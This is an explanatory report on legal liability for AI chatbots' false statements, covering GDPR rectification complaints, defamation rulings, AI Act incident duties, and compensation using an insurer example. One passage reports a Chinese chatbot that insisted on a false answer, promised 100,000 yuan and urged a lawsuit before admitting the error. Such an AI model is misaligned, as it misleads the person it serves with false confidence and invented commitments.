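Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for, without delay. Article 16 gives the person concerned the right to demand a correction, known as the right to rectification. The controller normally has a month to respond.

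Correcting a false statement about a person is routine in a database. If an insurer's files wrongly record that a policyholder made a fraudulent claim in 2023, staff find the entry, compare it with the evidence, correct it and tell anyone who received the old version.

Christakis explains that a language model generates text from statistical patterns and doesn't keep separate records about people. A false statement about someone may not appear anywhere in the training data, because the model can attach a real name to a kind of story that is common there.

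Finding the training data about one person is difficult. In 2023 someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models, and later complained to the Dutch regulator about the response. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but would miss other mentions. It found no match for this person's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The regulator closed the case as amicably resolved when the complainant didn't respond to its final enquiry, without establishing what the models had learned about them.

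Hamburg's data protection authority drew a more radical conclusion in July 2024. As Christakis summarises its paper, training turns text into numerical fragments and general patterns, so a language model contains no personal data and nobody can demand that the developer correct the model. People can still demand that the system's output be corrected. Critics reply that if a model can state Donald Trump's date of birth, the model must somehow contain the date. The French regulator and the joint body of German regulators seem to prefer a case-by-case assessment.

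Both sides accept that the GDPR covers outputs, so the dispute is mainly about the remedy. If the model itself contains personal data, a regulator could order the developer to change the model, but if only the outputs do, a filter might be enough.

### The wrong birth date

In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna-based group that brings privacy cases, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Christakis presumes the figure was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. The man had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not keep the false date from appearing without blocking all information about him, which would interfere with its own freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed. noyb adds in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that such a block applies only to certain prompts and leaves the false information in the system.

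In the complaint, noyb also accused OpenAI of failing to tell the man what data it processes about him, and asked for corrective measures and a fine.

OpenAI's reply makes sense if its filter can recognise only names. But software could check every answer that mentions the man for a date of birth and compare it with a verified one. OpenAI would have to keep the correct date in a separate record, and the right to rectification is well suited to records. The reply is therefore better evidence of the tools OpenAI had in 2024 than of what is technically possible.

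The case has moved slowly and was still listed as pending in December 2025, according to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Austrian regulator attempted a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the case. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025.

### The invented murders

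Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. A neighbour who recognised those details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

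noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, after OpenAI had answered his protest with a standard reply. It asked the regulator to:

- order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him
- restrict OpenAI's processing of his data during the investigation
- fine OpenAI

Fine-tuning is the least promising of these requests because further training is a poor way to correct a single fact. Editing or unlearning a fact is unreliable too. noyb conceded that OpenAI had since released a model that searches the web, which may make the story less likely to recur, but the original conversation still existed.

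noyb tried to keep the case out of Ireland. It complained only about OpenAI's US company and argued that the Dublin office had no real say over the model, since a LinkedIn search had found just 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer support. The case went to Dublin anyway, and the Irish regulator now leads it. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing, and the latest entry in its log was an update from the Irish regulator in June 2025.

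Neither complaint has therefore produced a ruling on accuracy. The Irish regulator's other recent work reveals little about its view. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, has separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. The omission is weak evidence about the complaints, because a different part of the regulator handles them.

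### The Rome judgment

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, is the only one to have reached a final GDPR decision against a generative AI service, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros over ChatGPT and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision.

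The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante opened penalty proceedings in January 2024, but the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless another regulator has already made a final decision.

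The Garante argued that only continuing breaches should go to Ireland. It had sent those and kept the ones it considered finished. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and objected that it would force a judge to examine the substance of each breach to find out who could rule on it.

Christakis and Monga (2026) reply in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court removed one regulator without showing that another could take over. A lead regulator's powers depend on the company's establishment in its country, and here the conduct came before the company was established there. If they are right, no regulator may be able to punish breaches that ended before February 2024. They consider the question unsettled and suggest it may be for the EU's Court of Justice to decide. Lawyers at ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), expect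 the Irish regulator to deal with the allegations instead.

The gap would probably matter less for noyb's complaints, because the inaccuracy looks like a continuing breach as long as ChatGPT can still produce a wrong birth date. The Italian case wouldn't have settled the accuracy question anyway, because the Garante's allegations concerned an unreported data breach, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, age checks and an earlier order to inform the public.

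As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* showed no appeal as of late November.

### When a false output breaks the law

noyb's argument is short. ChatGPT's statement about Holmen is personal data, it is false, and OpenAI has to ensure that personal data is accurate, so OpenAI broke the law. noyb treats OpenAI's notice that its output may not accurately reflect real people as an admission that the product can't comply.

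This argument covers both complaints, but it would mean that no chatbot that answers questions about people could operate legally, because every language model makes some errors. It also omits the words "every reasonable step". One false output doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to take a reasonable step beforehand. That defence is weaker once someone has reported the error, as both men did.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a more flexible view, which Christakis supports. In this view, how accurate an output has to be depends on what people use the system for and what the provider tells them about its reliability. A tool for checking job applicants would need to be more accurate about real people than one that helps novelists invent plots. The GDPR's reference to the purpose of processing gives this view a basis in the text.

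People plainly use ChatGPT to look things up, and OpenAI knows this. That weakens the argument OpenAI could make about the birth date, that ChatGPT is a general writing tool and its users know it makes mistakes. The argument is even weaker in Holmen's case, because readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence to doubt, and the correct details about his family made the false ones more believable.

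An EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT considered such warnings useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* says the taskforce's report covers November 2022 to February 2024 and gives only preliminary views. The taskforce also didn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

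A third argument is that some false output isn't personal data. If a user asks for a crime story with Holmen as the villain, readers learn nothing about the real man and have no reason to think they do. Demanding a "correction" of such a story would be odd, though it could still be cruel or defamatory. But falsity alone can't take a statement outside the GDPR, or the right to rectification would have nothing to correct. The deciding factor is whether the output is presented as fact. In both men's cases it was, and Holmen had asked a plain question, so this argument doesn't help OpenAI with either complaint.

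The flexible view seems the most workable, provided that a specific complaint changes what counts as reasonable. A provider can't check every sentence about every person in advance, but it can check for a reported falsehood. On that reading, OpenAI's problem in both cases is more how it responded after learning of the mistake than the mistake itself.

### Filters, search and deletion

The available remedies would have helped the two men to different degrees.

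| Remedy | Wrong birth date | Invented murders | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the name | Works, but hides everything else about him | Works | Affects everyone with the same name |
| Suppress one kind of statement | Works if the provider stores the right date | Works if the filter covers all claims of crime | May hide true reports |
| Search the web before answering | Probably works, since he is well known | Less reliable for a private person | Repeats errors on web pages |
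| Remove data from future training | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | May leave the model to guess |

Name filters are a crude way to prevent false statements about people. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal when he had exposed a bribery scandal. Another was David Mayer, a name that many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. Such a filter can stop a teacher called David Mayer from using the chatbot to edit his CV. Someone could also hide a blocked name in a web page to prevent the chatbot from summarising it.

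Suppressing one kind of statement does less damage. For a private person like Holmen, a provider could block any claim that he committed a crime, with little harm to anyone. The same filter would do harm if applied to a politician with a real conviction, so someone has to examine the evidence before switching it on. The filter must also recognise paraphrases, since "he served time for killing his boys" contains none of the words in "convicted murderer".

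Live search lets the model use sources instead of guessing, but only if reliable pages about the person exist. Many of the pages that mention Holmen are now about his complaint, so a chatbot that reports them correctly will still connect his name with child murder.

Deletion may be the least effective remedy for false statements about a person. Removing a saved conversation keeps others from finding it but doesn't affect the model's later answers. Filtering a person's data out of future training could even lead to more false statements, because models tend to guess about facts that rarely appear in their training data. Filtering therefore makes little sense for someone who wants accuracy, though someone who wants privacy may accept the risk.

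The insurer is in a different position because it uses another company's model. Christakis analyses only companies that run their own models, and notes that responsibility for a company using someone else's depends on the facts and the contract. If the insurer's assistant falsely told a customer that the neighbour whose pipe burst has a conviction for fraud, the insurer would probably have to deal with the neighbour's complaint, because it chose to send the assistant's answers to customers.

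The simplest precaution is to let the assistant state facts about people only from the customer's own file and decline questions about anyone else. Customers would lose little, since they rarely need an insurer to give them information about other people. Staff should also correct or annotate the saved conversation. Otherwise a claims handler may read the false statement about a conviction months later and assume the insurer had verified it.

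### Defamation claims

Unlike the GDPR, defamation law applies only to statements that damage someone's reputation, and in most countries it also requires that someone other than the victim saw the statement. It would not cover a wrong birth date, which damages nobody's reputation, and it might not help Holmen if he was the only person who saw ChatGPT's answer.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence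 and had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from repeating a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated xAI as responsible for what the Grok account had posted on X. Campact could not have used the GDPR because it is an organisation, and the GDPR protects only people.

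These rulings involved very different facts as well as different law, American and European. ChatGPT gave its answer privately to one sceptical journalist, while Grok posted in public. Walters wanted damages, and Campact only wanted the statement to stop. The Georgia ruling would be a weaker precedent in a case where readers believed the chatbot and the victim lost work as a result. Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Walters's defamation claim, but noyb uses similar warnings as evidence against the company under data protection law.

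### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus package that would amend the GDPR. It is separate from the package that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for developers to rely on their "legitimate interest" when they train AI on personal data. noyb objects that it would wreck core principles of the law. The changes were still proposals in June 2026, according to PPC Land.

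The accuracy principle and the right to rectification would not change. Under the proposed definition, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person. A developer could use this to argue that its training data or model contains no personal data. That argument would be much harder to apply to an answer that gives a man's full name, home town and number of sons.

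## Records, incident response and compensation

Fixing an assistant does not help a customer who has already acted on a false answer. The organisation has to find that customer, work out what they lost and compensate them. It can do this only if its software kept the right records at the time.

The insurer's faulty policy documents were in use for six hours, during which the assistant gave 2,500 answers, 750 of them false. Staff have since paused the assistant.

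### From the pause to the last payment

Before repairing anything, staff should save copies of the faulty documents and the assistant's instructions and settings. Restoring the earlier versions of the documents may take only minutes, but without those copies, nobody may be able to reproduce the false answers afterwards or explain them to a regulator.

Staff then have to find everyone affected. Reading all 2,500 answers at six minutes each would take 250 hours, or nearly four days for the ten reviewers on duty. Software could compare the answers with the correct documents much faster. But if it caught only 80% of the false ones, as the insurer's usual detector does, the insurer would never contact 150 of the affected customers. A safer approach is for staff to read every answer and use the software only to set the order, starting with answers about large losses and deadlines that are about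 to expire.

Some of the false answers will have led to wrong decisions. If the assistant told a customer they had 60 days to report a flood when the limit was 30, a handler may have refused the claim as late. Someone other than that handler should reopen it. If the assistant wrongly told a customer that a loss wasn't covered, the customer may never have claimed. Staff would then have no claim file to reopen and could find that customer only through the log of answers.

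The insurer could send all 2,500 customers a short notice on the same day and write individually to the 750 as staff identify them. The notice will worry 1,750 people who received correct answers, but it may stop someone from paying for repairs that the policy doesn't cover. Each letter should give the false statement and the correct one, and explain what the customer can still do and how to claim for a loss.

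The insurer can calculate compensation either by honouring the assistant's wrong answer or by putting the customer where they would have been if the assistant had described the policy correctly. Suppose the assistant wrongly stated that a policy covers garden walls up to 5,000 euros, and a storm then destroys the customer's walls, which cost at least that much to rebuild. The insurer would pay 5,000 euros to honour the answer. If the customer would otherwise have bought extra cover for 60 euros, the second method gives 4,940 euros, which is the 5,000 euros minus the premium they saved. If nobody sells such cover and the customer only wasted 300 euros on a surveyor, it gives 300 euros.

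At the earlier average of 200 euros per error, the 750 answers would cost about 150,000 euros. That figure is useful for setting money aside, but paying every customer 200 euros would be a mistake because most will have lost nothing and a few may have lost thousands.

The insurer must also report the incident to any authority entitled to hear of it, and add the failed questions to its regression tests.

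### What the log has to contain

Each field in the log supports a different part of this work.

| Field | What it is for | What staff can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and customer | Establishing what the assistant told whom | Contact the customer, or check a disputed account of the conversation |
| Time | Limiting the search to the six hours | Avoid checking all 10,000 of that day's answers, which would take 1,000 hours |
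| Model version | Checking whether the model changed as well | Rule out the model as a cause, or show its provider that an update was to blame |
| Document version | Finding the answers that used the faulty documents | Separate those answers from others given at the same time |
| Reviewer's action | Finding answers that a reviewer corrected before they went out | Avoid apologising for answers that customers never received, or learn why reviewers passed the others |

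Recording the document version matters most in a gradual release. If only 5% of questions had gone to the new documents, staff would have had 125 answers to read, which would take 12.5 hours. Without the version field, they would have to read all 2,500 answers to find the same errors.

A log is also useless if nobody can retrieve it. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, most mid-sized companies have policies on how long to keep records, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. The insurer could use its stop drills to test whether staff can retrieve logs, by asking them to list every customer who received an answer drawn from a given document.

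### Why a click on "approve" proves little

If the log shows that a reviewer approved one of the false answers at 14:02, an auditor still can't tell whether the reviewer had the policy open or had permission to reject the answer, or whether the software had already sent it at 14:01.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, turns this into a general test. A record can establish that a person could have intervened only if it shows that the person had the authority to do so and enough time before the output took effect. An ordinary log records that an action happened, when it happened and whether the rules permitted it. Adding more entries of the same kind doesn't supply the missing facts, and making the log tamper-proof shows only that nobody has altered it.

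Janssen's argument is about logic and covers only yes-or-no facts about particular events. He plans to test it by giving three panels of experts different kinds of records of the same cases, but has not reported results. He also accepts that a record with all the right fields may be incomplete or dishonest.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which model version was running, and whether it was still possible to intervene. Royce Priem points out in a reply that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so nobody can reconstruct them unless software captured them then.

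For each review, the insurer should therefore save:

- the exact text on the reviewer's screen and the policy passages the reviewer opened
- the times at which the reviewer opened the case and decided it
- what the reviewer had permission to do at that time
- whether the answer was still on hold

Such a record is good evidence that the reviewer had a real opportunity to catch the error, but it can't show that the reviewer paid attention. An organisation that expects to defend its oversight in court or before a regulator should therefore also keep the results of its planted-error tests.

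### The corrected draft that nobody filed

The version that is used also has to be the version the reviewer approved. In the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer had filed a petition full of false citations. He told the court that AI software normally writes his first draft and that he then verifies every citation. He said he had done so this time and had removed the false ones, but then made his final edits in the wrong file and submitted the AI's original draft.

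The court did not accept this as an excuse and referred him to the Florida Bar, which disciplines lawyers. It also read the version he said he had meant to file, which still left out the law that defeated his petition. That law had been settled since at least 1979. If his account is true, he removed the invented cases when he checked his work but missed this more basic error, then filed the wrong version, so the invented cases reached the court anyway.

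In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins uses the case to argue that organisations should tie each approval to a specific version. Software can do this by computing a fingerprint of the approved text and refusing to send anything with a different one. The insurer needs this too, because if a reviewer corrects a deadline but the messaging software still holds the original answer, the customer will receive the error even though the log shows a successful correction.

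Hopkins also describes AI-generated court transcripts that appeared to carry the signature of a real transcriber who had neither written nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. A typed name is therefore poor proof of approval, so the insurer's software should record who was logged in.

### Duties under the AI Act

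The EU's AI Act divides record-keeping and incident response between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system.

| Duty | Who bears it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Keep the logs under its control (Article 26) | Deployer | At least six months |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers (Article 20) | Provider | Immediately |
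| Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority (Article 26) | Deployer | Without undue delay |
| Tell the provider of a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authority (Article 26) | Deployer | Immediately |
| Report a serious incident to the authority (Article 73) | Provider | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure |

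The European Commission's *Article 12* lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results. For other systems, the article gives only the purposes of logging, such as spotting risks and supporting monitoring. The appliedAI Institute likewise notes that the AI Act doesn't specify what data to record. A provider could therefore comply with a log that omits the document version, so a deployer that needs this field should ask for it before buying.

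The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which would be too short for home insurance. A policy typically runs for a year, and a customer may discover only after a flood that an answer about flood cover was false. The insurer should keep its logs for as long as a customer could still bring a claim, within the limits data protection law sets on storing personal data. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep these logs with the records those rules already require.

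A deployer must suspend use of the system once it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no one has been harmed. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that learns of such a risk must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities.

Serious incidents are a narrower category. Agent Liability EU lists death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. The legal definition also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Purely financial loss is not on the list, so even if the insurer's assistant were a high-risk system, 750 false answers about cover would probably not count as a serious incident unless they led to some other harm.

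Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The longest it may take is 15 days, counted from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. On one reading, the 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware, so a deployer that waits two weeks to tell the provider leaves it one day to report. The phrase may instead apply only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place because it can't reach the provider. On either reading, the deployer should contact the provider on the first day. The first report is allowed to be incomplete.

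The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This could conflict with the wish to fix the fault immediately. Pausing the system and saving a copy, as the insurer did, avoids most of this conflict.

Reports normally go to the national authority where the incident occurred. If the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, they go to the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' account of the Commission's draft guidance. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, and the draft appeared eight weeks late (European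 Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

It is unclear whether the duty to report has begun. The July amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones Articles 12, 20 and 26, like Article 14, to December 2027 at the earliest. It doesn't postpone Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats that article as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in products. But the amendment also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and most older systems remain exempt, so few providers, if any, can have a clear duty to report today, though a provider that learns of a death would be unwise to rely on this uncertainty.

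### Air Canada and other chatbot operators

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case of a company paying for a chatbot's mistake, though the sum was small. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later explained that the airline didn't allow this. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ruled for Moffatt.

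Law360 reports that Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline in effect had to honour the chatbot's answer by paying Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the ordinary and bereavement fares, plus interest and costs.

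Poor records also hurt the airline. Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* explains that the airline argued its contract terms ruled out the claim but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed too. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. That makes little difference to the decision's value as a precedent, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

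A higher court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in 2026. A clinic's chatbot had falsely described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine, and a consumer organisation sued. The court held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible for the chatbot's statements and prohibited the false claims, but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, even when the companies are not at fault. The Canadian decision only weakly supports this, because it rested on Air Canada's lack of reasonable care. A company that could show regular testing and a low error rate would have had a better defence.

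### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled the other way in January 2026. A user had asked a chatbot about a university while helping a sibling apply, and it gave a false location for the main campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the same court. It admitted the mistake only after the user produced official admissions documents, according to City News Service. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* reports that the user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

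The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that in the court's view the system had no legal status, so its promise did not express the developer's intention or bind the developer. The court also classed generative AI as a service, which put it outside China's strict product liability rules, so the user had to show that the developer was at fault. An error alone was not enough. In Liang's account, Chinese providers have so far won such cases when they could show clear warnings and reasonable safeguards, such as document retrieval.

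The two rulings can be reconciled because their facts differ. The Chinese developer's general chatbot was wrong about a campus the developer did not run, while Air Canada misinformed its own customer about its own fares, which it could easily have checked. The insurer is in the same position as Air Canada when its assistant describes the insurer's policies. It might still not be held to an absurd promise, such as a prize for catching the assistant in an error, because a customer would have little reason to believe it.

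Liang advises providers to keep incident logs and every version of their warnings. The insurer would need both records to show what a customer had read before relying on an answer.

### Deloitte's refund

Professional firms may also have to repay clients for AI errors. Deloitte reviewed a welfare compliance system for Australia's employment department under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Its report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

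An academic noticed the errors and told a journalist. The journalist's enquiry led the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to demand a response from Deloitte by the end of the day. The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August. Deloitte refunded 97,587 dollars, about 22% of the contract's value. This figure emerged in a Senate hearing described in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte (2025) sent the department a written apology on 14 October, more than seven weeks after the article.

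Both Deloitte and the department had the report before the public did, yet an outsider found the errors. Looking up each reference would probably have exposed the non-existent papers before publication. The refund went only to the client and did nothing for readers who had already relied on the report. Reaching them would have required a prominent correction.

### Sanctions for invented citations

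The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court orders about AI hallucinations. As of 7 August 2026, it contained 497 US cases in which lawyers had relied on hallucinations, according to the Florida opinion in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026). The true number of false filings must be higher, because the database includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about. The figure also excludes filings by people who represent themselves.

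The consequences vary. In a Florida case described by Ropes & Gray, a federal court struck out the complaint, ordered the lawyer who filed it to pay the other side's legal fees, and referred both that lawyer and the one who drafted it to the Bar. People without lawyers can also face penalties. The California Courts Newsroom (2026) reports that a married couple who cited non-existent authorities must pay their opponents' fees for the appeal.

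Only an order to pay fees compensates the opponent, who had to spend time looking for cases that don't exist. A referral to the Bar may deter other lawyers but compensates no one. Neither helps the lawyer's own client, who may have lost a case through the lawyer's carelessness and would have to bring a separate claim for compensation.

The Florida Supreme Court has also amended its rules so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. This makes it easy to assign responsibility, because the court doesn't have to establish which tool or colleague introduced the error.

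### Dividing the loss between provider and deployer

A customer will usually claim against the deployer, because the deployer gave the answer. Whether the deployer can recover the money from the provider depends mainly on their contract and the cause of the error. The insurer uploaded the faulty policy documents itself, so it would bear the cost of the 750 answers. If the provider had changed the model without notice, the insurer might have a claim, but only if the contract required notice and the log showed that the errors began with the new version. Before signing, the insurer should ask for notice of changes, access to logs, help with investigations, and a cap on the provider's liability high enough to cover a realistic incident.

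A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. The manufacturer, usually the AI provider, is liable, including for defects that arise from later updates under its control. A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it.

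Courts can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. They can presume a defect if the defendant refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company that kept no log will struggle to rebut such a presumption.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a customer who was given the wrong deadline by the assistant. It might help someone who got an electric shock after the assistant wrongly told them it was safe to switch the power back on in a flooded kitchen. This is uncertain because the directive doesn't count information itself as a product, and courts will have to decide when a false answer makes the software defective.

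In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's contract and negligence law therefore still governs claims for financial loss, and a customer may have to prove what went wrong inside a system that only the insurer and its provider can examine.

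Article 110 of the AI Act lets consumer organisations enforce the Act through collective actions. It has applied since July 2026, under the amendment published by the Council of the EU. Collective actions make small individual losses more practical to pursue, but Article 110 only helps where a company has broken the Act. The insurer's 750 customers would probably have to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law, and on the insurer's own log to show what the assistant had told them.
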